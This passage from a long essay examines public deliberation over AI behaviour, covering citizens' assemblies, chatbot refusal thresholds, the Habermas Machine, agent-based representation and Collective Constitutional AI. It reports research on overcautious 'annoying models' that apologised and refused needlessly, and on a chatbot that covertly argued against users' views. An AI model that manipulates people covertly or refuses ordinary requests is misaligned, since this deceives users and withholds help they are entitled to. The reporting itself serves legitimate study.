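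Maas and Moreno Inglés argue that real control would require the power to refuse. Without it, someone who opposes a system can either help to improve it and let the organisers count her as a participant, or stay away and have no influence. Amsterdam's Participation Council advised on a model it didn't want, and the city changed the inputs and carried on.

To make refusal a real option, organisers should ask about it before they sign a contract or spend most of the budget, and describe what would happen instead. Turning down a welfare model usually means keeping caseworkers, who have biases of their own, so the panel needs evidence about them too. It may make sense to ask twice, before the design starts and again after testing, because people can't know at the beginning how well the model will work.

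No panel can refuse chatbots on behalf of the world, because if one company withdrew its product, most users would move to another. But a panel could refuse something narrower, such as a particular feature or the chatbot's use in a country's schools. Ovadya and colleagues say people might democratically decide the safety thresholds a model must meet before release. Setting a threshold that a model can't yet meet amounts to refusing its release until it can.

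Being most affected by a system doesn't always entitle people to a veto over it. Welfare applicants have a strong claim to a veto over a system that exposes them to investigation, particularly when most of them have done nothing wrong. But employers would be among the people most affected by software that detects unpaid wages, and hardly anyone would let them block it.

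## Running the deliberation

Even when a panel has real power, its organisers can steer its decision through their choice of question, speakers or facilitators, without telling members what to think.

In most citizens' assemblies, members receive a question, learn about it, discuss it in small groups, draft recommendations and vote. DemocracyNext's *before the assembly*, part of its guide for organisers, recommends at least four full days for this. It also recommends that a separate organisation run the assembly and have the final say on procedure. In an assembly on the chatbot's cut-off, that would stop the developer from running a discussion of its own product.

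### Asking a question people can answer

Suppose the developer asks, "Should we set the refusal threshold of our chemical-hazard classifier at 0.05?" Members who don't know what a classifier score means can only guess or defer to the engineers. The wording also breaks the rules in DemocracyNext's *Checklist for choosing and wording the Assembly question* (2023), which tells organisers to avoid yes-or-no questions and to share a dilemma instead of selling a solution. A better version might be:

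> People ask this chatbot about dangerous household chemicals. Nearly all of them want to stay safe, a few want to hurt someone, and the chatbot often can't tell them apart. How do we want it to respond?

Engineers can then work out what different answers would lead to. Imagine that the classifier sorts 10,000 requests into 9,000 with a 0.1 per cent chance of being harmful, 900 with a 4 per cent chance and 100 with a 40 per cent chance. Members could compare these policies:

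| Policy | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 85 | 0 |
| Refuse the riskiest 100 | 45 | 60 |
| Refuse the riskiest 1,000 | 9 | 924 |

Members who choose the middle policy would accept 60 wrongful refusals to stop 40 harmful answers, but not another 864 to stop 36 more. This means they judge a harmful answer to be between 1.5 and 24 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. Engineers can calculate from this that the cut-off should be between 4 and 40 per cent, so nobody on the panel has to name one. Members would also need to know roughly how many harmful answers lead to an injury and where else a worried parent could get help. They should be free to reject all three policies, for example by asking for a warning without the recipe.

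Organisers can influence the answer by how they word the question, even if all their numbers are correct. They could say that the strictest policy turns away 924 harmless people, or that it answers more than 90 per cent of harmless requests. To see how much the wording matters, they could try each version on a different group of people before the assembly starts. If the groups give very different answers, the members should see both versions.

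It is harder to notice when organisers have kept a subject off the agenda. If they ask only how strict the chatbot should be, members can't easily reply that the manufacturer should change its products. Amsterdam's Participation Council had a similar problem when it objected to the screening system itself. One sign is that members keep raising a subject and facilitators keep ruling it out. The final report could list those subjects so that readers know what members wanted to discuss.

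### Choosing what members hear

DemocracyNext suggests that a group of experts with differing views prepare 50 to 200 pages of background material and a list of speakers. Each speaker gets the same amount of time, and members can call other speakers if they think something is missing.

A briefing can be accurate but one-sided. For example, a toxicologist might describe one poisoning in painful detail, while the people a chatbot wrongly refused to help appear only as a percentage. The developer often has most of the evidence about an AI system's safety, so organisers may struggle to find anyone else who can describe the system.

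Equal time doesn't guarantee balance. If nine out of ten toxicologists think an AI's answer about a chemical adds almost nothing to the label on the bottle, giving the tenth half the time would mislead members about the facts. But no one has that kind of expertise on how many refusals are as bad as one poisoning, so members should hear the best case for several views. Organisers therefore have to separate factual claims from value judgements before they divide the time.

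Surveys can help reveal a slanted briefing. If organisers survey members before the speakers and again straight afterwards, they may find that nearly everyone has moved towards the view of whoever commissioned the assembly. But that could also happen because the evidence favours that view. A fairer test is to ask the strongest supporters of each position whether the briefing presents their case as they would.

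Nobody can "scrub power relations from democracy", in the words of the Knight First Amendment Institute essay on democratic publics, but organisers can publish the names of the speakers and funders, along with the briefing. Outsiders can then check more than they usually can about a private meeting between a lobbyist and a minister.

### Who speaks and who is believed

If 100 people share an hour equally in one room, each gets 36 seconds to speak. In groups of eight, each gets seven and a half minutes. That is the main reason for using small groups, but a few confident people can still take most of the time.

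The political scientist Lynn Sanders argued in *Against Deliberation* (1997) that discussion favours people with status, because others are more likely to listen to them and to find their way of speaking reasonable. She cited studies of American juries in which men and people with higher-status jobs tended to talk more. Iris Marion Young, whose account of domination supports one argument for democratic control, later described "internal exclusion" in *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000), where people are included in a discussion but not taken seriously, perhaps because they are angry or tell a story instead of making an argument. Yet a woman who cries while describing an investigator's visit may be giving the group its best evidence about what a wrongful flag does.

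Facilitators can ask everyone to write down their views before anyone speaks, then invite each person to speak in turn. At assemblies run by Extinction Rebellion, a climate campaign group, facilitators read out a statement that "confident speakers are not always right". Reading out a statement is easy, though it probably does little by itself.

Organisers can measure speaking time, but they also need to track whose suggestions reach the draft, because claimants could speak for their full share of the time and have no effect. An anonymous questionnaire after each session can show whether claimants felt less able to speak than other members. In small groups, people who lean the same way can talk one another into a more extreme position. Moving members between tables makes this less likely. Organisers should also keep each table's notes, since the person who reports back may leave out ideas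 they didn't like.

### Drafting and voting

In DemocracyNext's guide *during the assembly*, small groups draft recommendations, everyone reviews them, and the groups revise them several times. The guide suggests asking the authority that commissioned the assembly whether the drafts are clear. This feedback can be useful, but it could also weaken a recommendation, for example by changing "Refuse only when a warning would not be enough" to "Take appropriate care". Members have the final say on wording, so they can undo such a change if they notice it. Anyone who suspects interference can compare the drafts and look for changes that no member proposed.

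Each recommendation then needs the support of 75 to 80 per cent of members. On a panel of 100, 26 people could block a recommendation under the lower threshold and 21 under the higher one. This stops a narrow majority from speaking for everyone, but it favours vague wording. If 70 members want the chatbot to refuse the riskiest 100 requests, their proposal fails, but "The chatbot should balance safety and helpfulness" could pass with 95 votes.

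The guide tells members to vote on whether they agree with a recommendation's intent, even if it isn't perfect. That may be enough when civil servants can sensibly fill in the details, but with a chatbot the dispute may be entirely about the details. Before the vote, engineers could describe two very different systems that would both satisfy the recommendation. If members would welcome one and be appalled by the other, the recommendation needs more drafting.

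DemocracyNext says members can vote by raising their hands. A secret ballot takes only slightly longer, and it protects people who don't want to disagree with their neighbours in public. If a trial show of hands gives a very different result from the ballot, members were probably under pressure.

### Fishkin's trilemma

James Fishkin, who developed the deliberative poll, argues that it is hard to have mass participation, political equality and deliberation all at once. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain what is usually missing:

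| Method | What it achieves | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale vote | Participation and equality | Voters may not have thought carefully about the question |
| Open online forum | Participation and deliberation | Organised groups can have more influence than everyone else |
| Deliberative poll | Equality and deliberation | Hardly anyone can take part |

Much of the problem with deliberation is the time it takes. If a million adults each spent 40 hours on one question, they would spend 40 million hours in total, or about 20,000 years of full-time work. Consultation can be slow even without a mass assembly. American patients, doctors and advocates helped rewrite the rules for allocating donated kidneys, and many of them praised the result, but the process took 20 years, according to Tessler and colleagues.

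AI can reduce some of the cost, because software can transcribe, translate and summarise far more discussion than a human facilitator could. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects this to allow structured dialogue among tens of thousands of people instead of dozens. But *Habermolt* (2026) points out that participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. This takes up their free time, so AI helps much more with the organisers' side of the trilemma than with the participants'.

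### The Habermas Machine

Researchers at Google DeepMind built a system that drafts statements for a group, and named it after Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe how it works with groups of about five people:

1. Everyone privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
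2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from those opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the system selects the best by running an election with the predicted rankings.
4. The participants rank the leading drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
5. The system uses the criticisms to write new drafts, and the participants rank those too.

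This takes about 15 minutes per question, and the participants never speak to one another.

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and picked one person in each at random to write statements for the other five. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the person's 44 per cent. The human mediators had some training and could earn a bonus, but they weren't professionals, so a skilled facilitator might have done better. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but people agreed with them more even after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters thought the machine's statements were clearer and more informative, but no fairer as summaries of the group's opinions.

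The groups also moved closer together. In one set of groups, the share in which everyone was on the same side rose from 23 to 39 per cent. People who only read and rated one another's opinions didn't converge in this way, so the mediation seems to have made a difference. But convergence was similar in rounds where the human's statement won, which suggests that the procedure may matter more than the AI. The AI's statements also reflected minority opinions. Minorities made up 29 per cent of the groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29 per cent in the first statements and 36 per cent in the revised ones.

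The researchers then held a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people who matched the British population on characteristics such as age and ethnicity. After deliberating, 75 per cent wanted fewer people in prison, up from 60 per cent. Opinions on Brexit didn't change. The assembly met for three one-hour sessions and heard no expert testimony. The machine doesn't check facts, so five people who share a false belief could get a well-written statement of it.

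Critics doubt that this is deliberation. In Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, the technology researcher Henrik Skaug Sætra compares it to people sitting alone in pods. Sætra objects that the researchers didn't measure whether participants came to trust or respect one another, and worries that people who consider the machine neutral will examine its statements less carefully. Tessler conceded that the approach is "minimally deliberative", according to The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine*.

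Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, criticises the choice of questions. A language model generated them from examples the designers had written, and the designers removed any that seemed likely to provoke offensive comments. One example was about horoscopes, but Palomo Hernández notes that none was about regulating big technology companies, such as DeepMind's owner. Palomo Hernández accepts that a group could use the machine on its own questions, so this is a stronger objection to the experiment than to the tool.

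The machine's goal is also disputed. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe's argument that Habermas never thought deliberation should aim at consensus. People have to be open to agreement to reason together, but they may still end up disagreeing. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a disagreement. That would be useful to a chatbot's developer, who needs to know whether nurses and parents want different things. But the machine selects the drafts it predicts people will like, which may not be the ones that describe their disagreement most clearly.

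Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, would keep language models out of formal democratic decisions, because people who lose need a transparent procedure they have reason to accept. A member who loses a vote can ask for a recount, but can't easily check a model's prediction of how they would have ranked 30 drafts. In this system, participants rank the final drafts themselves, so the predictions control only which drafts they see, but that is still a form of agenda control. The second model may also be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English, which would give them less influence without anyone intending it.

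These problems get worse as the group grows. Tessler and colleagues suggest that 1,000 people could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would combine the tables' statements in clusters of ten and then combine the clusters' statements, and people could check the statement at each stage. But if each stage followed its majority, six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters could decide the result, which is only 216 people out of 1,000. A machine that gave minorities more weight might avoid this, but somebody would have to verify that it had worked and that the machine hadn't added opinions nobody held.

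For now, the machine seems most useful at the drafting stage. After hearing the evidence and talking to one another, members could ask it for several drafts, then edit or discard them.

### Sending an agent instead

Perhaps software could deliberate for people who don't have time to do it themselves. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested a system in which an AI agent interviews a person and then represents them in a discussion with other people's agents. Another AI, the Policy Writer, drafts a policy and revises it as the agents talk.

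The researchers first had agents representing simulated people hold 1,000 discussions about how to govern large groups of AI agents. The agents agreed on a text at the first opportunity every time, much as everyone in a human assembly might vote for "balance". So the researchers gave them a task that made agreement harder, dividing a budget between four AI safety priorities. They measured each simulated person's influence by how closely the final budget matched the one that person wanted. Someone who wanted a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent would score 80 out of 100 if the group chose 25 per cent for each, because the group allocated 20 per cent of the money differently.

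In 5,947 of these simulated deliberations, agents had more influence if their instructions told them to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Speaking later and asking for specific numbers also helped. Among the underlying models, Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and Mistral Large the least. These are versions of the inequalities that Sanders and Young described. A shy person's agent doesn't have to be shy, but someone who knows how to instruct an agent, or can afford a better one, may get more of what they want. The researchers suggest limiting how often each agent can speak, but they haven't tested this.

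They also ran a preregistered study, meaning that they published their hypotheses beforehand. In it, 746 Americans tried three ways of dividing a budget, in random order:

| Process | What the person did | Average satisfaction out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Single AI | Gave an interview to one AI, which wrote the policy | 6.1 |
| Pluralistic agents | Gave an interview to an agent, which joined a discussion | 6.9 |
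| Direct discussion | Joined a discussion with four AI agents | 7.6 |

Most people preferred to take part themselves. The researchers report that pluralistic agents closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82 per cent of the gap in perceived fairness. The satisfaction figure comes from a questionnaire people filled in after each process. By the same calculation, the agents closed about 58 per cent of the gap when people compared all three processes at the end, and 40 per cent when they rated their satisfaction during the process.

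In the study's "direct discussion", each participant talked only with bots, which one participant found hard to keep up with. The study therefore doesn't show how agents compare with a citizens' assembly, where members can hear from a nurse or a welfare applicant in person. When the researchers asked people to imagine a discussion with other humans, half preferred that and half preferred agents.

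An agent might also prevent the person it represents from learning anything. Participants changed their own budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they joined the discussion and 13.9 when an agent joined for them. The difference is small, but it could be larger in a longer process with real people. Anthis and colleagues also suggest using agents where companies or governments can't share private information with the public. People would then find it very hard to tell whether their agents had represented them well, because the agents could see evidence that they couldn't.

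### When an AI can out-argue the members

When members discuss a question with AI agents, or ask an AI to explain the evidence, the AI may be more persuasive than any other participant. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people tried to change others' minds in 18,978 text conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the issues and prepared for about eight hours. The debaters moved people's agreement with British policy proposals by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

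The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can produce. In the first experiment, it wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. This fits the finding that wordier agents get more of the budget, and it suggests that assemblies should make the AI write short messages and wait its turn. But the coached debaters were still about twice as persuasive as ordinary members of the public, so an AI that matched them could easily dominate a table of eight.

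Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found much less to worry about in everyday use. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot, which for some of them covertly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks this had moved support by about 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points. The covert persuasion was weak partly because the subject seldom came up, and 40 per cent of those given the covertly persuasive chatbot never had a conversation that mentioned it.

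This offers little reassurance about an assembly, because its members have agreed to spend days on a single subject. A chatbot that helps them with it would be in much the same position as the one in the open conversation.

Members are supposed to change their minds when they hear good reasons, so persuasion isn't necessarily bad. But in Velez and colleagues' experiment, the AI argued against whatever each person already believed, and it moved both supporters and opponents of a basic income. If an AI can push people in either direction, a change of mind doesn't show that they came closer to the truth. In an assembly on AI safety, the company supplying the AI may also have a stake in the answer. Organisers could use AI for transcripts and translation, and have human experts answer questions about the merits. If members do want to consult an AI about the arguments, someone independent should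 write and publish its instructions, and members should see it argue for both sides.

### Satisfaction and legitimacy

Experiments like these can show whether people liked a process, thought it was fair or changed their minds. This is useful, because people are unlikely to keep attending meetings they hate. But good ratings can't make a decision legitimate for the people who disagree with it, most of whom never took part. A company could get excellent ratings for a pleasant discussion after choosing the question and the speakers to suit itself, and a fair assembly might get poor ratings from the members who lost.

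Anthis and colleagues measured fairness by asking participants questions such as whether the process had upheld ethical standards. We may learn more about legitimacy from their simulations, even though no real people took part. People don't have an equal say, however satisfied they are, if they can get a larger share of a budget by telling their agents to be long-winded and stubborn.

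## Turning what people decide into rules for an AI system

An assembly's written decisions don't change how a chatbot behaves until engineers turn them into training data and tests. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, collected principles from the American public and trained a language model on them in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. They believe nobody had done this before.

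### From public statements to a trained model

For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 adults who roughly matched the US population in age, gender, income and region. Participants used Polis, a website that collects opinions from large groups, to read short statements about how a chatbot should behave and vote to agree, disagree or pass. After 30 votes they could add statements of their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. They never discussed the statements with one another, so the process was closer to a survey that respondents help write than to a citizens' assembly.

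The organisers removed about three-quarters of the statements, leaving 275. The software then sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted, one nearly twice as large as the other. For each statement, the organisers multiplied the share of one group that agreed by the share of the other. They kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in the constitution Anthropic's staff had written. The cut-off was a score of about 0.72, which a statement could reach with 85 per cent agreement in both groups, or with 95 per cent in one and 76 per cent in the other.

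Next they merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Anthropic trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's own constitution, and kept everything else the same, including the data and settings.

Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, the company's post about the experiment, is unusually open about the judgement calls along the way. The main ones were:

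| Decision | What the organisers did | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Whose views to collect | Sampled US adults | Included other countries, or recruited through groups such as Black in AI |
| Who could take part | Chose people who had recently read about and discussed generative AI | Taught newcomers about it first |
| Which examples to show | Wrote 21 opening statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution | Chosen different examples |
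| What to remove | Cut statements that were hateful, duplicate, unclear, irrelevant or technically infeasible | Kept more of them |
| How to combine votes | Multiplied the two groups' support | Counted everyone's votes together |
| How many ideas to keep | Matched the 95 in Anthropic's constitution | Kept them all and given popular ones more weight |
| What to do with repeated ideas | Merged them | Left them in, so that common ideas counted for more |
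| Which prompts to train on | Used the same prompts for both models | Written prompts to suit the public's principles |

Three years ago, the organisers removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because a chatbot had no means of reporting anything. AI agents can now send emails, so they could report a crime, and the public's view on whether they should might be worth having. The screening also excluded the people who knew least about AI, although AI may affect them just as much.

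### How the public's model compared

The two models were about equally capable. The public's model scored 72.3 per cent on a broad test of knowledge, compared with 72.4 for the standard model, and 85.6 per cent on school mathematics, compared with 85.2. Raters found them about equally helpful but judged the standard model slightly more harmless, a difference equivalent to winning about 53 per cent of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call this difference only just statistically significant, while Anthropic reports no significant difference.

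The clearest difference was in bias. One test measures whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question doesn't contain enough information to answer, such as which of two people did something wrong. The public's model relied on stereotypes less in all nine categories, and one of the largest improvements was on disability. The public's constitution included a principle favoring responses that suit people with disabilities, which Anthropic's lacked.

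Only the constitutions differed, so their wording is the most likely explanation, although the experiment was small, with only one pair of models. The same principle would presumably have had the same effect if an Anthropic employee had written it, but none had. This supports Dewey's point about the shoe, because people outside the company thought of something that people inside had missed.

The public's model was also slightly worse at matching Americans' answers to political surveys, by two to three percentage points for every group from very liberal to very conservative. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give political opinions. People can want a chatbot to be impartial without being impartial themselves, so a developer can't learn how they want an AI to behave from their political opinions alone.

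Anthropic had trained small models for research. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it added a principle on disability to that model's constitution, based on the 2023 experiment. In January 2026 it published a much longer constitution, which its staff wrote with comments from outside experts. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) could find no attempt to involve the public in Constitutional AI other than the 2023 experiment. So the public seems to have contributed one principle to Claude 3's constitution and had no organised part in writing the current one.

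### OpenAI's consultation on its Model Spec

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study of public views on the Model Spec, the written rules the company was already using for its models. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States, and all could read English. Each person saw between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. Participants didn't read the Model Spec itself.

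OpenAI then had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same answers according to the Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80 per cent figure is hard to interpret because OpenAI chose the prompts and, as it admits, the ranking model had already been trained on human preference data. The model's rankings might therefore have matched people's even if the Spec had been quite different. OpenAI could check this by having the model rank the answers again without the Spec.

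Researchers and an AI model both turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's staff reviewed them. OwnYourAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), a consulting firm's summary, reports what happened to three of them:

- **Adopted:** a clarification that models may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic or candidate, as long as it doesn't exploit the characteristics of particular people or groups.
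- **Declined:** letting models tailor political content more closely to its audience. Many participants favoured this, but OpenAI thought the risk of individual targeting on a large scale was too great.
- **Deferred:** allowing erotica for consenting adults. Many participants supported this too, and OpenAI agreed in principle but wanted better safeguards first.

OpenAI had a good reason to decline the second proposal. Participants compared answers to individual prompts, and a leaflet written for one voter looks harmless. They may not have considered that ten million such leaflets might harm society. But the company could have explained this to them and asked whether it changed their minds. It didn't check any of its final proposals with participants, and it lists this among the study's limitations.

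The two companies gave the public different kinds of influence. Anthropic's participants supplied nearly all the principles for a model that hardly anyone would use, while OpenAI's participants helped change a few rules for products with hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI decided which rules to change.

### Why the method of counting matters

Imagine that 100 people vote on two statements, and that 70 of them belong to group A and 30 to group B:

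| Statement | Support in A | Support in B | Total votes | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% (63 people) | 10% (3 people) | 66 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 |
| Y | 60% (42 people) | 60% (18 people) | 60 | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 |

X wins if the organisers count votes, and Y wins if they multiply the groups' support. Huang and colleagues multiplied, to protect minorities from the "tyranny of the majority". That seems right if X says that a chatbot should promote group A's religion. But multiplying protects group B just as well if X says that a chatbot should never insult immigrants and group B consists mostly of people who enjoy insulting them.

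The cut-off in the experiment was strict. A statement backed by everyone in the larger group and 70 per cent of the smaller one would have failed, despite having about 89 per cent support overall. The result also depended on how many groups the software found. Support of 85 per cent in each group was just enough with two groups, but with three it would have given a score of 0.61, which was too low. Because the software grouped people by their votes, disabled people or welfare claimants would have had their own group only if they voted alike.

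A rule that favours broad agreement also leaves out whatever people disagree about. There was one statement that the AI should put the common good before individual preferences or rights, and another that it should put individual liberty before collective welfare. Neither had enough support in both groups, so the public constitution left the question open. When a user's wishes conflict with other people's interests, the model's response therefore depends on the rest of its training, which Anthropic designed.

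Social choice theory is the mathematical study of rules for combining people's preferences. Bachmann and colleagues point out that developers combine preferences at many stages of building an AI system, usually without saying so. The field's most famous result is the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem of 1951. It concerns rules that take any set of individual rankings of three or more options and turn them into one ranking for the group. Arrow proved that no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

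- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too.
- The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's ranking always decides the group's.

Majority voting can fail to combine people's views into a single ranking. Suppose three people consider whether a chatbot should warn, refuse or answer. One ranks the options warn, refuse, answer. Another ranks them refuse, answer, warn, and the third ranks them answer, warn, refuse. Two of the three prefer warning to refusing, two prefer refusing to answering, and two prefer answering to warning. The majority's preferences go round in a circle, so they give no ranking. Organisers can avoid the circle with another method, such as giving points for each place in a ranking, but then the group's choice between two options can depend on how people rank a third.

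Arrow's theorem doesn't apply directly to Polis, where people accept or reject statements one at a time, but a similar problem arises there. Suppose three people vote on these statements:

| | The chatbot should answer every lawful question | Asking how to pick a lock is lawful | The chatbot should explain how to pick a lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
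| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person is consistent, but the majority's three positions contradict one another. Requiring more than two-thirds support for each position would prevent this. Fewer than a third of the people would then reject each one, so at least one person would accept all three. Since that person is consistent, the three positions can't contradict one another. This is an argument for high thresholds like the 75 per cent that DemocracyNext recommends. The drawback, again, is that the group decides less.

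Deliberation may help people see their options as points on a single line, such as cut-offs from 1 to 10 per cent. If everyone has a favourite point and likes other options less the further they are from it, majority votes can't produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and the middle person's favourite beats every other option. In 2013, James Fishkin, the philosopher Christian List and two colleagues compared people's rankings before and after deliberative polls and found that they fitted a single line better afterwards, especially on subjects that had received less public attention. But discussion can also help by producing an option that isn't on the line, such as a warning without the recipe.

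People may also find a better statement. Suppose group A learns why group B dislikes X and writes a new version, Z, that 80 per cent of A and half of B support. Z gets 71 votes and a product of 0.40, so it beats both X and Y under either counting rule. If nobody can find such a statement, the organisers still have to choose a rule. They should do so before the vote, when they don't yet know which statement it favours, and publish the results under the other rule as well.

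### What people mean by "truthful"

A statement can also win broad support because people understand it differently. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale studied answers from PRISM, a survey in which 1,500 English-speaking online workers in 75 countries wrote two to five sentences on how an AI should behave. Forty-nine per cent asked for truthfulness, and no other value reached 25 per cent.

Most of those people used only words such as "factual" or "accurate". The ones who explained what they meant wanted different things. Some wanted the AI to present every side and let them decide. Others wanted it to rely on trusted sources, preferably a consensus of experts, or on research that had passed peer review. Some wanted unpopular facts, or facts they thought "political correctness" was hiding.

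Principles chosen by the public can conflict in a single answer. The public constitution in Anthropic's experiment favoured information that "reflects all sides of a situation" and also discouraged expanding on conspiracy theories. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained at length why scientists think it was real, while the standard model refused to answer. Many people would call that explanation truthful, but someone who wanted every side might also have expected the case for a hoax. Nobody had asked the participants which principle should take priority.

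The percentages in the PRISM analysis are rough. People spent a median of 13 minutes on the whole survey, so their answers show what came to mind first, and someone who didn't mention truthfulness presumably still doesn't want a chatbot to lie. Sorting the answers also took judgement. Two people who sorted them independently had an agreement score of 0.49, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The evidence that people mean different things by truthfulness is stronger than the evidence for the percentages, because anyone can see the different meanings in the quotations.

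People also disagreed openly. Of the 15 per cent who mentioned whether an AI should seem human, 57 per cent wanted it to and 33 per cent didn't. Many people attached conditions, for example that an AI should never sound human "unless otherwise asked". A written rule can include such a condition, which here would satisfy most people on both sides. Conditions like this work less well for safeguards that protect somebody other than the user. Of the 11 per cent who mentioned safeguards, nearly two-thirds wanted them and about a quarter opposed them, with some opponents calling them censorship.

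Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also argue that the frequent factual errors of well-funded models suggest that current training methods fail to identify what people want, since people clearly want accuracy. But developers may know that people want accuracy and still not know how to achieve it. That would be a technical problem, which asking more people wouldn't solve.

### From a written principle to a model's behaviour

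Even if everyone understands a principle the same way, the trained model may not follow it. Anthropic's first attempts in the experiment produced what it called "annoying models", one of which responded to "hey" by apologising for its inappropriate and harmful previous responses. The training data had rewarded harmlessness much more than helpfulness. Engineers fixed this by giving the harmlessness data less weight, without changing either constitution, so a participant who had read only the constitution could not have predicted how either version would behave.

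The choice of training prompts also matters, because a model learns from a principle only if the principle helps distinguish between answers to those prompts. If few prompts come from people with disabilities, for example, a principle about accessibility has little effect. Anthropic thinks using the same prompts for both constitutions was probably a mistake.

Principles also need interpreting. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares AI models to judges, who must apply general rules to cases nobody foresaw. In law, each decision makes the rule's meaning clearer for the next judge. An assembly could likewise decide 20 difficult cases along with each principle, and engineers could use those decisions in training. More specific wording may also help. *C3AI* (2025) cites Kundu and colleagues' finding that a few general principles made a model relatively harmless but specific ones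 gave finer control.

*C3AI* also noted, in February 2025, that nobody had yet studied how closely a model trained this way follows a particular principle. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure either, but when they typed some of the public's principles into both models, the public's model tended to express agreement and the standard model tended not to. This is weak evidence, because a model can express agreement with a principle in one conversation and violate it in the next.

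Ordinary tests can miss the hardest cases. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 91 prompts in which values conflict, the people affected disagree, or important information is missing. For example, a security expert might ask for code that finds weaknesses in software without saying whether the owner has given permission. Of the 364 responses, only 13.7 per cent dealt properly with the difficulty, and another 13.5 per cent did so partly. The prompts were artificial and meant to be hard, so these figures don't show how often models fail in everyday use. They do suggest that an assembly should ask for results on difficult cases as well as an average.

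### Testing the behaviour with participants

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's consultation to develop a more direct test. Participants had ranked answers to each prompt and rated criteria for a good answer from −10 (something to avoid) to +10 (something to do). They could also add their own criteria. For a prompt asking whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, some criteria called for arguments on both sides, while another called for a clear stance. The researchers published a full set of about 15,000 criteria and a core set of up to four compatible criteria per prompt. They could then score any new answer by the criteria it met.

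In a test of the scores, 982 people ranked new answers to 140 of the prompts; 685 of them had taken part in the original study and 297 had not. Individual participants preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The scores were better at predicting the group's average ranking, putting about three-quarters of pairs in the right order. They are therefore useful for spotting problems but too unreliable to replace people's judgements.

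The scores also depend on how people's views are counted. In the full set, a criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion rated by 16 people therefore counts only twice as much as one given the same rating by a single person. The core set has the opposite weakness, because it favours the views of the largest groups. For example, one prompt came from a parent who wanted help explaining to a child the family's beliefs about being gay. A core criterion required the answer to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as others, a view some religious parents would reject.

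An assembly could combine these ideas in a test of its own. Suppose its members have decided that a chatbot should warn people about dangerous chemicals without giving a recipe:

1. Before training, members judge sample answers to a range of requests, including some where the principle conflicts with another one. Engineers train the model on some of these cases and set the rest aside.
2. After training, members see the new model's answers to the remaining requests, mixed with answers from the old model. Without knowing which is which, they say whether each answer follows the principle as they meant it.
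3. Organisers compare members' verdicts with one another, and look separately at groups such as nurses and parents.
4. People who weren't in the assembly repeat the test, because members may have learned to read the principle in a way that nobody else would.

If 95 per cent of members agree on what the chatbot should do, but it does it in only 60 per cent of cases, the engineers have more work to do. If the members themselves are split 60 to 40, more training won't help, because they still need to settle a disagreement that the wording hid. Members may also dislike the result even when the chatbot does exactly what they asked. For example, a nurse might find that the warning leaves out the one fact she needs to treat a patient. The members should then be able to change the principle, since they wrote it before seeing how it would work in practice.

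## Making the result binding and checking that it was

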